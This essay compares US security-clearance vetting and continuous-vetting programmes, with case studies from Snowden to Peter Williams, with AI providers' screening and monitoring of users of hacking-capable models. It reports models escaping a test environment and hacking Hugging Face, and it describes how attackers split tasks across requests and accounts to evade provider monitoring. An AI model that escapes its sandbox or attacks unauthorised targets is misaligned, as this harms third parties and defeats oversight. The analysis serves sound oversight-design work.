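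Guideline F treats financial trouble as a risk because people who badly need money may commit crimes to get it. Needing money is a plausible motive for selling an exploit or joining a ransomware group, but debt is common, and most people in debt are not criminals. A payment card in someone else's name would be a more direct warning, and the company would see it without asking about anyone's finances.

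Guideline B matters because foreign intelligence services recruit and coerce people and run their own hackers. An AI company has reason to worry about a user who works for such a service, but much less reason to worry about a user whose grandmother lives abroad. Rules that treated the two alike would exclude a large share of the world's security researchers.

Under Guideline L, a company could ask who else an applicant does security work for, which could reveal a tester who also supplies exploits to a questionable broker. The original wording is far too broad for this purpose, because any work for a foreign organisation, or for anyone who publishes analysis of protected technology, can count as a possible conflict.

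Guidelines A and C concern loyalty to the United States, which companies with customers in many countries can't sensibly demand. Only the part of Guideline A about support for terrorism or sabotage is worth keeping. Guideline C is a poor warning sign even for the government, since under SEAD 4, dual citizenship isn't disqualifying unless the person has a conflict of interest or tried to hide the citizenship.

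Sexual behaviour, alcohol, drugs and mental health matter to the government partly because a spy could exploit them, or because impaired judgement could lead to a leak. They are only weakly linked to deliberate misuse of a hacking model. Companies would also have trouble interpreting answers to questions about them. Under Guideline I, adjudicators are supposed to consult a mental health professional whom the government accepts, and a software company's account reviewers have no equivalent. Anti-discrimination law is another obstacle. Guidelines J and M already cover private conduct that involves an attack on someone, such as breaking into an ex-partner's phone.

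### One researcher, judged twice

A hypothetical 30-year-old American finds software vulnerabilities for a small testing firm. At 16, she used a stolen password to enter her school's grading system and change two friends' marks. The school suspended her, and the police brought no charges. She owes $40,000 on credit cards after eight months without work, and has kept to a repayment plan for a year. Her parents and brother live abroad, and she calls them every week. Her brother works for a state-owned telephone company.

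For a clearance, the school incident raises concerns under Guidelines M and J, since J covers crimes even if they were never charged. Her age at the time and the 14 years since should mitigate both. The form's question about altering systems without permission covers only the last seven years, so she would not have to list the incident there. But an interviewer may well ask about hacking, which Braeman described in 2007 as a standard question. If she denied the incident, the lie would raise a new concern under Guideline E and could do her more harm than the break-in.

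The debts fall under Guideline F. Losing her job counts as a cause largely beyond her control, and the repayment plan shows that she acted responsibly. If she can document both, she would probably pass. The combination still carries some risk. In *ISCR Case No. 23-00919*, Hale (2025) denied a clearance to an applicant whose case raised concerns about finances, computer use and criminal conduct.

Her family is the hardest part of the case. Weekly calls are too regular to dismiss as casual contact, and her brother's employer gives a foreign government some leverage over him. The adjudicator would consider which country it is, whether it is known to target Americans for secrets, and how strong her ties to the United States are. If the country were a close ally, she would probably get the clearance. If its intelligence services were known to pressure people through their relatives, the rule about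 doubt could lead to a denial, even though she had done nothing wrong as an adult and had little control over her family's situation.

Suppose her firm applies for Anthropic's Red Team Access and names her as a user. Anthropic would need to know that she is who she claims to be, that she works for the firm, and that clients approve her tests. It would also want to know whether she has misused computers recently and whether anyone else can use her account. The school incident is too old to matter much. Her debts give her a possible motive to sell exploits, but a large payment could also tempt someone without debts. Limits on what the account can do would reduce the risk in both cases.

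A foreign service could press her to run jobs on the model or to hand over flaws she has found for clients. The risk is real, but a government with capable hackers gains less from her account than from a secret it can't get elsewhere. Anthropic should probably approve her for ordinary penetration testing without asking about her family. Such questions would be easier to justify for Specialized Access, its most restricted tier.

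SEAD 4 covers a person's character and connections, so the company would have to add its own questions about her competence and her clients' consent.

### Judgement and prediction

Critics can fairly object that the guidelines rest more on judgement than on tested predictions. Rivera's decision states that the guidelines "presume a nexus" between the listed conduct and a person's suitability. Once the government proves the conduct, the applicant has to explain it or show why it no longer matters. Nobody has to show that people with credit card debt, for example, leak more secrets than others.

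National Security Law Firm's *Most People Encounter SEAD-4 Too Late—and Misunderstand It Immediately* goes further and argues that SEAD 4 tells adjudicators "how to justify the decision they choose". The firm sells its services to applicants, so it has an interest in making the process look hard to predict, but the hacking cases give its claim some support. Rivera attributed his applicant's break-ins mainly to immaturity, since the applicant was a college student at the time. Braeman's applicant was also a student, but Braeman reasoned that such a bright student should have known better. Both views are sensible, and a judge could have applied either one to either case.

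The government can reasonably defend the guidelines, though more on fairness than on accuracy. Betrayal is so rare that it would be hard to show which traits predict it, even with a large study. Published guidelines and written reasons at least let applicants see what counted against them and answer it. Discretion also helps some people whom a strict rule would exclude. A ban on anyone with a history of unauthorised access would have stopped both Malone's and Rivera's applicants, who had become skilled security workers with their employers' support. But the decisions don't record whether either man went on to deserve the trust.

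AI companies can test their criteria more easily because they can see how approved users behave. A company could keep each applicant's answers and reviewers' ratings, then check how they differ between users it later bans for misuse and users it doesn't. If applicants with a verified employer proved no safer than those without one, it could drop that check. The comparison would miss users who hid their misuse well. It would also leave out rejected applicants, though the company could learn about borderline cases by giving some of them limited access on a trial basis. Even so, a company with thousands of approved users could learn within a year or two whether its questions help predict misuse.

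## Continuous vetting and the monitoring of AI use

An adjudicator judges applicants on the facts at the time, and those facts can change. The US government used to recheck clearance holders only through periodic reinvestigations, typically after five years for a Top Secret clearance and ten for a Secret one. If police arrested someone a year after approval, the agency might not find out for years unless somebody reported it. Investigators also had to split their time between reinvestigations and new applicants. By April 2018 the backlog had reached about 725,000 cases, according to GAO, and the government began Trusted Workforce 2.0 that year partly to reduce it.

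Continuous vetting replaces most of this work with automated record checks. Agencies phased out reinvestigations slowly. The Performance Accountability Council reports that they scheduled 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025 but only 73 in the spring of 2026. DCSA retired the reinvestigation product that June. DCSA (2026) still requires contractors' cleared staff to submit an updated questionnaire every five years, which can reveal matters that no database records, such as a close friendship with a foreign official.

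### From a record to a decision

Clearance holders consent to the checks when they sign their questionnaire. They can opt out later, but their agency then can't confirm that they remain eligible, according to ODNI's *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), which describes the narrower system that preceded continuous vetting. The checks cover criminal activity, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, credit reports, commercial public records and the person's clearance status. In 2020 they did not cover social media.

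Suppose police arrest an engineer with a security clearance for fraud. Software compares the new record with rules about what is relevant to security and sends an alert. As DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* explains, staff then assess whether the alert is valid and worth investigating. They must confirm that the record belongs to the engineer and not, for example, to someone with the same name. Investigators gather the facts, and an adjudicator applies the usual guidelines. The adjudicator can uphold, suspend or revoke the clearance, and DCSA may also work with the engineer to resolve the problem. Under ODNI's rules, an alert is only a lead, so nobody should lose a clearance because of one alone.

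Continuous vetting does not track which secret files a clearance holder opens. Agencies monitor activity on classified networks through their own insider threat programmes, and DCSA describes its vetting as a complement to that work. Clearance holders must also report certain events themselves, such as foreign travel. Monitoring and self-reporting both depend on people acting on what they learn. Colleagues of Jack Teixeira, an airman who leaked secrets online, saw warning signs well before his arrest in 2023.

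### What the alerts find

The Performance Accountability Council reports DCSA's estimate that continuous vetting identifies problems three years earlier than the old system for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. These figures seem slightly high, because a problem arising at a random point in a five-year cycle would be, on average, two and a half years from the next check, or five years in a ten-year cycle. But many reinvestigations started late and took months, which could explain the difference.

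In 2021, DCSA received an alert about a warrant for attempted murder one day after the incident, according to the Department of Defense. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* reports another case, in which DCSA validated an alert eight years before the person's next reinvestigation was due, and police made an arrest. Officials chose these examples to promote the programme, so they show it at its best.

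The number of alerts that need review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, Czyz told Congress. Adding people and data sources produces more alerts, so the rise doesn't show that cleared people are behaving worse. Many alerts concern matters that the person or someone else has already reported. According to the council, continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new, actionable alerts a quarter for every 100 people enrolled. For the 4.18 million people DCSA vetted in fiscal 2025, that would be about 47,000 a quarter, less than half of the third-quarter total. If this is roughly right, self-reporting works better than one might expect. But the system also finds a lot that nobody reported. ClearanceJobs' *How security clearance reform makes all of government more efficient* (2024) reports 54,000 previously unreported alerts that year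 up to June.

An actionable alert is worth following up, but it may come to nothing. The council's quarterly figures don't include how many alerts end in a suspension or revocation, but ratings from the Department of Homeland Security give some idea of how serious alerts are. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the department handled more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter and rated 92% of them low risk, 6% medium and 2%, or about 10,000, high. Review took 13 days on average. The department must count alerts differently from DCSA, since it reported several times as many as DCSA had for most of the government.

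Automation has made it easy to find possible problems, but investigators still have to resolve them, which takes them away from other work. The Performance Accountability Council reports that pending investigations prompted by alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, which contributed to the growing queue that new applicants now face.

### Incomplete coverage and weak measurement

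In the spring of 2026, continuous vetting covered 78% of the workers the government wants to enrol. The government had already enrolled the whole national security workforce, including clearance holders, so the gap was among people in less sensitive jobs. Only 54% of workers in public trust positions were enrolled, although the target was to enrol all of them by September 2025. Enrolment of low-risk workers is due to start in the summer of 2027.

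The council rated its progress on managing risk "Poor" that quarter, which on its scale means falling significantly short of targets or milestones. It had already lowered the rating from "Fair" one quarter earlier, when enrolment was stuck at 74%. It attributed the latest rating mainly to delayed improvements to the service. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed also said the delays to NBIS had disrupted their use of continuous vetting.

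GAO has also criticised the government for not measuring whether the system works. In 2017 it recommended that ODNI develop performance measures. A later GAO review, reported by the trade publication MeriTalk, found that ODNI had still not assessed the programme's performance. ODNI replied that it already had measures of the process and its outcomes. GAO (2025) did not include the recommendation in its September 2025 list of open, unclassified recommendations, so GAO may eventually have been satisfied. But GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that over 60% of selected data that ODNI used to oversee clearances in fiscal 2024 were not reliable enough.

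Agencies surveyed by GAO said the chief benefit of the reforms was real-time information about their staff, mainly from continuous vetting. It's harder to tell whether continuous vetting prevents leaks. Alert counts show that officials learn more and learn it sooner, but someone who plans to leak secrets may have no arrests or debts to find. ODNI acknowledges that record checks can't guarantee protection against malicious insiders.

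Contractors have a more practical complaint about unresolved alerts. At a meeting with DCSA on 2 September 2026, LaToya Coleman of the contractor Mantech said that these alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes. Industry representatives asked what kinds of alerts DCSA receives and how long it takes to resolve them. They also wanted DCSA to involve company security officers earlier, since these officers know who still works at the company and how to reach them. According to ClearanceJobs, DCSA said it was collecting more data and had trouble contacting some people, including those who had changed employers. More than 900,000 contractor employees are enrolled, so delays for even a small share would affect thousands.

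An AI company that flags approved users would face the same demand for answers. A security team locked out while responding to a break-in can't wait 13 days. The company could avoid some of the government's trouble by publishing from the start how many alerts it handles, how many prove justified and how long customers wait for a review.

### What an AI provider sees

AI companies can see every prompt and response that passes through their systems, but they don't receive a feed of their users' arrests or credit reports. When a model works as an agent, they can also see its tool calls, the commands it sends to other software, such as an instruction to scan a server. Their monitoring is therefore closest to the government's monitoring of classified networks, although companies often describe their programmes in terms of trusted people.

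OpenAI increased its monitoring when it announced GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026. Johnson reports that the model checks in with the company more often when a user requests high-risk actions, and OpenAI also watches for rule-breaking by the model itself. The second kind of monitoring has no parallel in clearance work. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. If a model strays from its instructions like this during a penetration test, an honest user's account could attack the wrong company, which no check on the user's background would predict.

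The table compares what each system would probably detect.

| Event | Continuous vetting | AI provider's monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrest for computer crime | Alert, often within days | Nothing, unless it reaches the news |
| Sudden heavy debt | Alert from a credit report | At most a failed payment |
| Request for a working exploit | Nothing | Visible immediately |
| Model attacks a system without permission | Nothing, unless police act | Visible, but the provider must know which targets are permitted |
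| User attacks a system with other tools | Nothing until police act | Nothing |
| Someone else uses the account | Nothing | Possibly a new device, location or kind of work |

### Conduct or life events

A user's conduct on a hacking model is usually better evidence of misuse than debt, travel or even most arrests, which have only an indirect connection to hacking. A command to encrypt a stranger's files is part of an attack. Monitoring conduct also lets a provider act sooner. The government's alert about the attempted murder warrant came very quickly but still after the incident, while an automated filter can stop a model before it sends the command. Monitoring conduct is also fairer, because a user with money trouble or relatives abroad attracts no suspicion as long as the work is legitimate.

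Monitoring is difficult mainly because approved users routinely do things that look suspicious. As in the React case, the prompt may not show who owns the target.

Providers could ask a testing firm to register in advance the internet addresses its client has authorised and the dates of the test. Software could then compare each tool call with those details. The firm could still forge the client's permission, but a reviewer could check the claim by contacting the client. This approach would suit Anthropic's Red Team Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Red. It would work less well for researchers who study software on their own machines and have no client.

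Volume is another problem. Suppose 10,000 approved users each send 50 requests a day on 60 working days in a quarter. If a filter wrongly flags one request in a thousand, reviewers will face 30,000 false alarms. At the government's rate, continuous vetting of the same 10,000 people would produce about 113 new, actionable alerts. A provider would therefore have to group flagged requests by account and send only the most worrying patterns to a human, and it would miss some real attacks as a result.

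Life events have one advantage over usage logs, because they can reveal what a user does elsewhere. A tester who breaks no rules on OpenAI's platform but goes to prison for extortion should lose access, and OpenAI's logs would not show the crime. Legal limits on access to records will probably keep private companies from copying the government's checks. A cheaper substitute would be to search news reports and public court announcements for the names of users with the most dangerous access, and to verify any match before acting on it.

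### How attackers can avoid monitoring

A careful attacker can split a job into harmless-looking parts. One request might ask for a review of some code, another for a test of the flaw it contains, and a third for a program that collects saved passwords. A filter that checks each request alone could pass all three. Reviewing the account's whole history gives the provider a better chance of detecting the attack, but the attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or take some to another company. An open-weight model on the attacker's own computer can do part of the job with no provider watching.

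Stolen or borrowed accounts cause a different problem, because the person using the account isn't the one the provider approved. OpenAI's hardware security keys don't stop a user from handing a key to a friend, or malware from taking over a computer after its owner has logged in. A sudden change in working hours, location or type of target can indicate that someone else is using the account. It can also mean that the approved user is travelling or has a new client, so a new identity check makes more sense than an immediate ban.

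Job changes can also leave accounts in the wrong hands. The government removes people from its record checks when they no longer have a sponsor, yet DCSA still has trouble with people who have left their jobs. An AI company depends on the customer's administrator to remove former employees. The company could require the administrator to confirm the user list every month, and could suspend any account the administrator doesn't confirm.

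What users do outside the platform is the hardest to monitor. An approved tester can have a model write an exploit for a client's server, save the file, and use it a month later against a hospital. Monitoring can't prevent this, because the original request was legitimate and the attack doesn't touch the provider's systems. It can help investigators afterwards if the provider has kept its records. If they recover the exploit from the hospital's network, the provider can search for the account that produced it. The prospect of being traced might also deter some users who have given their real names.

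### What providers keep

Under a zero data retention arrangement, the provider keeps no copy of prompts and outputs. An automated filter can still examine each request as it arrives and block obvious attacks. But human reviewers can't reconstruct a task that was split across several requests, and nobody can match recovered attack code to an account. Zero data retention therefore removes most of an AI provider's advantage over a government that relies on record checks. Anthropic's verification programme generally comes with data retention.

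Security teams have good reasons not to want their prompts stored, since these can contain a client's source code or details of unfixed flaws. A provider that stores this material for thousands of testers holds a list of ways into their clients' systems, and would be as tempting a target as the government's vetting files were in 2015. As a compromise, the provider could delete ordinary sessions after a few weeks and keep flagged ones longer. Alternatively, the customer could keep the full logs and hand them over if the provider raises a specific concern. A dishonest customer could alter the logs, but the provider could keep a digital fingerprint of each one, which would expose any change without revealing the contents.

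How a company uses people's data matters as much as how it stores the data. In late October 2026, OpenAI began telling members of Daybreak Blue that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse". The change was to take effect at the end of November, even for users who had set their accounts not to share data. Johnson reports that many users reacted angrily because they feared OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with their businesses.

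Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that the company had since clarified the policy. He said users could still opt out of having their Daybreak work used for model training, and that OpenAI would use the data only for safety purposes, because members of the programme often do higher-risk work.

OpenAI's position is reasonable as clarified, but the original wording gave users good reason for concern. Users accept having their sessions reviewed for signs of an attack in exchange for a less restricted model. Training a commercial product on the same sessions is a separate use, and a user can accept the review without accepting the training. Matin's explanation doesn't make clear whether users can refuse uses that fall in between, such as training a misuse filter on real sessions. Clearance holders at least sign a form that authorises checks for a stated purpose. OpenAI could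 similarly list in the access agreement who may read a session, how long the company keeps it and which systems it may help to train.

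## Snowden, Teixeira and other failures

In several of the worst security failures since 2013, an agency or employer had evidence of a problem and did not act on it in time. Edward Snowden, Jack Teixeira and Asif Rahman held Top Secret clearances when they leaked classified documents. Aaron Alexis held a Secret clearance when he killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Peter Williams, an executive at a defence contractor, sold his company's hacking tools to a Russian broker. Five notorious cases among millions of cleared people can't show how often vetting fails, but court papers and official inquiries describe in some detail what went wrong in each.

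### Edward Snowden

In 2013 Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists secret documents about American surveillance and fled to Hong Kong and then Russia. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) describes his vetting in detail and puts the number of documents he took at about 1.5 million.

The only negative item in Snowden's first Top Secret investigation, which began in 2005, came from a woman who knew him and advised against giving him access. A counsellor recommended him without reservation, he passed a polygraph, and he got the clearance. In 2006 he joined the CIA as a junior computer technician, and between October 2007 and April 2008 his supervisor counselled him six times about his behaviour.

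Snowden moved to an NSA contractor in 2009. NSA security staff checked the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database, found nothing against him and approved his access. About three weeks later, the database held a CIA entry about him, but the NSA received no alert. The public version of the committee's report redacts the entry's contents. The committee thought it unclear whether the NSA would have acted on the entry, but the CIA did act on it in 2010, when it refused to let Snowden work on its systems as a contractor. His employer, Dell, found him a job that needed no clearance, and in 2012 it sent him back to the NSA.

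A reinvestigation between those two jobs should have revealed the CIA's doubts about Snowden. The contractor U.S. Investigations Services (USIS) finished it in May 2011 and reported nothing adverse. Its investigators did not verify his CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there. They also did not independently check a past security violation he had reported. The only character references they interviewed were the two he had named, his mother and his girlfriend.

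Snowden's job as a systems administrator in Hawaii gave him far more access than he needed. Starting in July 2012, he copied files in bulk with two common download programs that the NSA kept on its network for legitimate use. He used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' personal drives, and he talked several of them into giving him their login credentials. Moving large numbers of files was part of his work, so the copying set off no alarms. A fellow administrator asked Snowden why his drive was so full, but he gave an explanation that fit his duties.

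A phone call to the CIA in 2011 might have stopped Snowden, since the CIA had already turned him away based on what it knew. But quarrels with managers are weak grounds for denying a clearance, and an adjudicator who knew the whole story could reasonably have approved him. Tighter limits on what one administrator could search and copy would have reduced the damage even if he had been approved. According to the committee, Defense Department inspectors found as late as 2016 that the NSA had not effectively carried out the improvements it planned after the leak.

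Snowden's supporters regard the committee's report as biased, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). His lawyer, Ben Wizner, called it dishonest, according to IBTimes UK's *Congressional report finds Edward Snowden did 'tremendous damage' to US*. Their criticism has merit, because committee staff did not interview Snowden and learned what his NSA coworkers thought of him from officials who had read reports of other people's interviews. The summary also states flatly that he never earned the equivalent of a high school diploma, but a footnote mentions an associate who claims to have seen records that he did.

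These weaknesses mostly affect what the committee wrote about Snowden's character and motives. There is less reason to doubt the committee's criticism of the 2011 reinvestigation, which rests on a separate review by the government's counterintelligence office.

### USIS

USIS was the government's largest supplier of background investigations, and Federal News Network reports that it had checked both Snowden and Alexis. In January 2014 the government sued USIS for fraud. The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014) describes how a vetting system can fail without anyone lying about an applicant.

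At the time, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) ran most federal background investigations and hired companies to do much of the fieldwork. After a USIS investigator wrote a report, a second employee had to review it for gaps before USIS sent the case to OPM. The price ranged from $95 to $2,500 a case, and OPM paid most of it when the case arrived, so every report waiting for review delayed revenue for USIS.

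The complaint alleges that, starting in March 2008, USIS managers had staff release cases that had not been reviewed, a practice they called "dumping" or "flushing". Software marked large batches of reports as reviewed and sent them off. Staff dumped the simplest reports first and moved on to harder ones when they needed to meet revenue targets. In April 2010, the employee who did most of the dumping wrote to his supervisors, "Flushed everything like a dead goldfish." By September 2012, USIS had allegedly released at least 665,000 investigations with one or more unreviewed reports, about 40% of its total for the period.

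The government accused USIS of skipping the review of those reports, but most of the interviews and record checks behind them may have been sound. It is hard to tell how many were not, partly because the dumping made quality harder to measure. One USIS employee complained in an email that the company couldn't get a clear quality rating while it was dumping half its cases.

OPM came close to discovering the practice in April 2011, when it looked at a week of data and found that a few employees had released implausible numbers of reports, many of which no reviewer had opened. USIS blamed software faults, and the alleged dumping went on for another 17 months, though the company paused it while auditors were in the building. Under a second contract, USIS did the final review of some cases for OPM, including its own. It allegedly used what it learned there to avoid dumping the kinds of cases that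 federal staff were likely to examine. OPM paid USIS $11.7 million in performance bonuses for 2008 to 2010.

The case began with a lawsuit by Blake Percival, a former USIS executive. The company went bankrupt in February 2015. That August, the Justice Department announced a settlement in which USIS and its parent gave up at least $30 million that they claimed OPM owed them. No court ruled on the allegations, but the internal emails in the complaint make them hard to dismiss.

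Snowden's reinvestigation took place during the period of the alleged dumping. The complaint doesn't name the people investigated, so it's unclear whether anyone reviewed his file. A competent reviewer should have noticed that the file contained nothing from the CIA.

### Aaron Alexis

Alexis was investigated in 2007, when he was joining the Navy and before the alleged dumping began. Seattle police had arrested him in 2004 for shooting out the tyres of a construction worker's vehicle. On his enlistment form he denied any arrest in the previous seven years, according to The Washington Times (2013).

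Investigators found the arrest anyway and asked him about it. According to The Hill's *DOD left in the dark on Navy Yard shooter's criminal past*, they reported to the Navy that he had "deflated" the tyres and did not mention a gun. The Navy then did not object to a Secret clearance. A Reuters story carried by NDTV explains part of the omission. Seattle police had declined to share details of the arrest, and the state's court database did not show that a firearm was involved. The House Oversight Committee's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014) counted 450 police departments that did not cooperate with federal background investigators, including those of New York City and Washington.

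The investigators apparently relied on Alexis's own account, which they had good reason to distrust because he had just concealed the arrest. The Navy might well have refused the clearance if it had learned that a recruit had fired a gun in a parking dispute three years earlier and then lied about being arrested.

By September 2013, Alexis was a computer technician at the Navy Yard, employed by a contractor called The Experts, and his next reinvestigation was still years away. His supervisors were worried about his mental state but did not tell the authorities. The Navy's own investigation concluded that the attack "would have been interrupted" if they had, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Investigation says Navy Yard rampage could have been prevented* (2014), since a formal report might have led the Navy to cancel his clearance and his access to its sites.

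That conclusion seems a little too strong. Revoking his clearance would have kept him from entering the Navy Yard as an employee, but it would not have treated his illness or taken away his shotgun. If continuous vetting had existed, it could have alerted the Navy to his later arrests, but probably not to what his supervisors had noticed.

### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira's colleagues noticed many warning signs before his arrest, and some of them recorded what they saw. He was a junior computer technician in an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, for sharing Top Secret material, including intelligence on the war in Ukraine, with a group on the chat service Discord.

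According to prosecutors, Teixeira's high school suspended him in 2018, when he was 16, after a classmate heard him talk about guns, petrol bombs and racial threats. He said he had been talking about a video game. Local police later refused him a firearms permit because of the remarks, so both the school and the police had records of them before he received his Top Secret clearance in 2021. But adjudicators routinely excuse conduct at that age, and talk of violence isn't an obvious sign that someone will leak documents. A stricter adjudicator might have turned him down, but the decision to clear him was defensible under the guidelines.

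The way Teixeira's unit handled him is much harder to defend. Memos that prosecutors filed in court show that in September 2022 a supervisor caught him taking notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop. In October his superiors ordered him to stop making "deep dives" into intelligence that his job did not require. Early in 2023, another colleague saw him viewing such material again, but he kept his access throughout.

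The Air Force's inspector general investigated the unit and concluded that people there knew Teixeira was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action, but found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was passing it on (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* says proper reporting could have ended the leak several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people and removed the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley. In November 2024 a federal judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

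Better vetting before 2021 might have stopped Teixeira, but his supervisors had a surer chance in September 2022, when they could have suspended his access while security staff investigated his notes. After two warnings without consequences, he probably concluded that he could carry on.

### Asif Rahman

Rahman seems to have given his employers no comparable warning. He joined the CIA in 2016 and had a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented material. On 17 October 2024 he printed two documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, took them out of the building, photographed them and sent the pictures to people who were not authorized to see them. The documents were on social media the next day, and prosecutors said at a hearing that the leak forced Israel to delay the strikes.

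The CIA analyst had been taking documents home since the spring, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA analyst pleads guilty to transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*. He altered copies to hide where they came from. After the October leak he destroyed a phone and an internet router, and he rewrote his journals to conceal his opinions of US policy. The FBI arrested him 26 days after he printed the two documents. In June 2025 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA analyst sentenced to over three years in prison*.

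*CIA Analyst Sentenced To Prison For Releasing Documents*, published by The Dissenter, an outlet sympathetic to leakers, reports that Rahman had faced a threat to his safety while working for the CIA in Iraq. His lawyers argued that events in the Middle East from the autumn of 2023 revived the trauma, and his lawyer told the court that he had acted from "misguided compassion". A defence lawyer has every reason to present a client this way, but the government conceded that he had not meant to injure the United States.

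If the account is even roughly right, no investigation in 2016 could have found the cause, because it did not yet exist. Continuous vetting would probably have missed it too. The CIA's controls on paper documents failed, and for about six months an analyst was able to print Top Secret documents and take them home. Investigators identified him quickly once the documents were public, which suggests that the CIA had useful records but didn't examine them early enough.

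### Peter Williams

Williams is the closest match to a user who misuses a hacking model, because he sold tools for attacking computers. He was general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence company L3Harris. Trenchant finds unknown software flaws, builds exploits for them and sells these only to the US government and selected allies.

According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them for cryptocurrency to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* identifies the broker as Operation Zero and reports that it resold tools to at least one other buyer. Williams's contracts were worth about $4 million, but he received roughly $1.3 million.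 He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in February 2026. According to Zero Day, the court ordered him in May to pay his former employers $10 million; prosecutors had sought $35 million.

Williams's record before 2022 looked excellent. He is an Australian who had served in his country's air force reserves and worked for its signals intelligence agency, so he had presumably passed a government's vetting at least once. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* draws on court papers in which he and his family describe his depression, burnout and the pressure of being the only earner. Prosecutors blamed greed, and noted that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same three years.

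He would have been hard to catch through financial checks, because the roughly $1.3 million he spent on cars, holidays, jewellery and a deposit on a house was extravagant but not impossible on his salary. A new American investigation when he moved to Washington in July 2023 would also have come too late, because he had first contacted the broker 15 months earlier.

Trenchant kept its exploits on a network not connected to the internet, but Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all the data, activity and logs on it. He copied the tools to a portable drive, moved them to his own computer and removed anything that pointed to him or the company. When the FBI warned Trenchant in October 2024 that some of its code had reached a foreign broker, the company had Williams oversee the internal inquiry. One of Williams's subordinates lost his job as a result. Williams kept selling, and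 sent the last tool days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts.

Trenchant could have limited the damage by requiring a second person's approval to copy the tools, and by giving the inquiry to someone with no access to them. Neither measure would have required anyone to judge Williams's character correctly.

His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products and not classified. If so, the rules that protect government secrets did not directly cover them, even though their sale could do as much harm as many leaks do. Those rules also don't directly cover the output of a hacking model, which could do similar harm.

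The comparison with AI has limits. Williams stole finished tools from his employer, and the investigation began when the employer's code turned up with people who should not have had it. An approved AI user could instead sell new exploits written by a model. No employer would be missing anything, so investigators would have to start from the AI provider's records.

An AI provider has one advantage over a government, which can't make leaked documents any less useful by revoking the leaker's clearance. Exploits stop working when software makers fix the underlying flaws, so they need updates. Operation Zero agreed to pay Williams extra for these, including $10,000 a month for support on one tool. A seller who relied on a model for updates would lose that help when the provider closed the account, although an open-weight model might replace some of it.

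### Which failures AI companies would inherit

The table sorts the cases by the failures that contributed most to each. Some appear more than once.

| Failure | Cases | Position of an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad investigation | Snowden's 2011 reinvestigation; Alexis in 2007; USIS's skipped reviews | Inherits it wherever it relies on employers or outside firms |
| Ignored warning | Teixeira; Alexis in 2013 | Can avoid part of it, since it sees the conduct directly |
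| Excess access | Snowden; Teixeira; Rahman; Williams | Can avoid much of it with technical limits |
| Change of mind after clearance | Rahman; probably Williams | Inherits it in full |

AI companies that leave background checks to their customers risk relying on inadequate checks. The firms that carry out the checks may be paid for each one, as USIS was, which would give them the same reason to rush. An AI company could repeat a small random sample of checks itself. It could also look, as OPM did in 2011, for reviewers who approve applications without opening them, and reject vague explanations that blame software faults.

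Ignored warnings should be less of a problem for an AI provider that sees its users' conduct directly, though Teixeira's supervisors also saw what he was doing and did not stop him. An AI company will be reluctant to cut off a paying customer over something ambiguous. It could decide in advance to suspend a customer's access to the riskiest functions after a second breach of the rules, until someone outside the sales team has reviewed the account.

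Access is easier to limit on a hosted model than in an office full of documents. Software can check targets, cap how much an account does in a day, and apply the same limits to a company's most senior tester as to a new recruit. The caps would be hardest to set for testers who normally use the model heavily, because their usual work could hide misuse, as Snowden's routine file transfers hid his copying.

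An entry check can't catch people who change after they pass it. Rahman in 2016 and Williams before 2022 would probably have passed any test that OpenAI or Anthropic now applies. A provider has to detect the change from how the person uses the model, and it may have only weeks, because a user can produce and sell an exploit much faster than Rahman collected documents.

The inquiry at Trenchant also suggests a precaution for handling alerts. A provider that flags an account at a testing firm would naturally ask the firm's administrator to explain, but the administrator may be the culprit or work for the culprit. Before granting its most dangerous tier of access, a provider could require the customer to name a second contact who doesn't use the model or report to anyone who does.

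## How many bad actors screening can catch

Almost everyone who applies for a clearance is honest, which limits how well any screening method can work. If guilty people are rare enough, even an accurate test will flag far more honest people than guilty ones. An AI company faces the same problem when it decides who may use a hacking model.

Four numbers describe how well a screen works. The base rate is the share of applicants who are guilty, meaning the people the screen is supposed to stop. Sensitivity is the share of guilty people it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags. A reviewer with a flagged file on the desk needs to know the share of flagged people who are guilty, which follows from the other three:

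share of flagged people who are guilty = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

People easily confuse the share of flagged people who are spies with sensitivity, which is the share of spies the test flags. A test that catches 80% of spies can still be wrong about more than 99% of the people it flags.

### The polygraph

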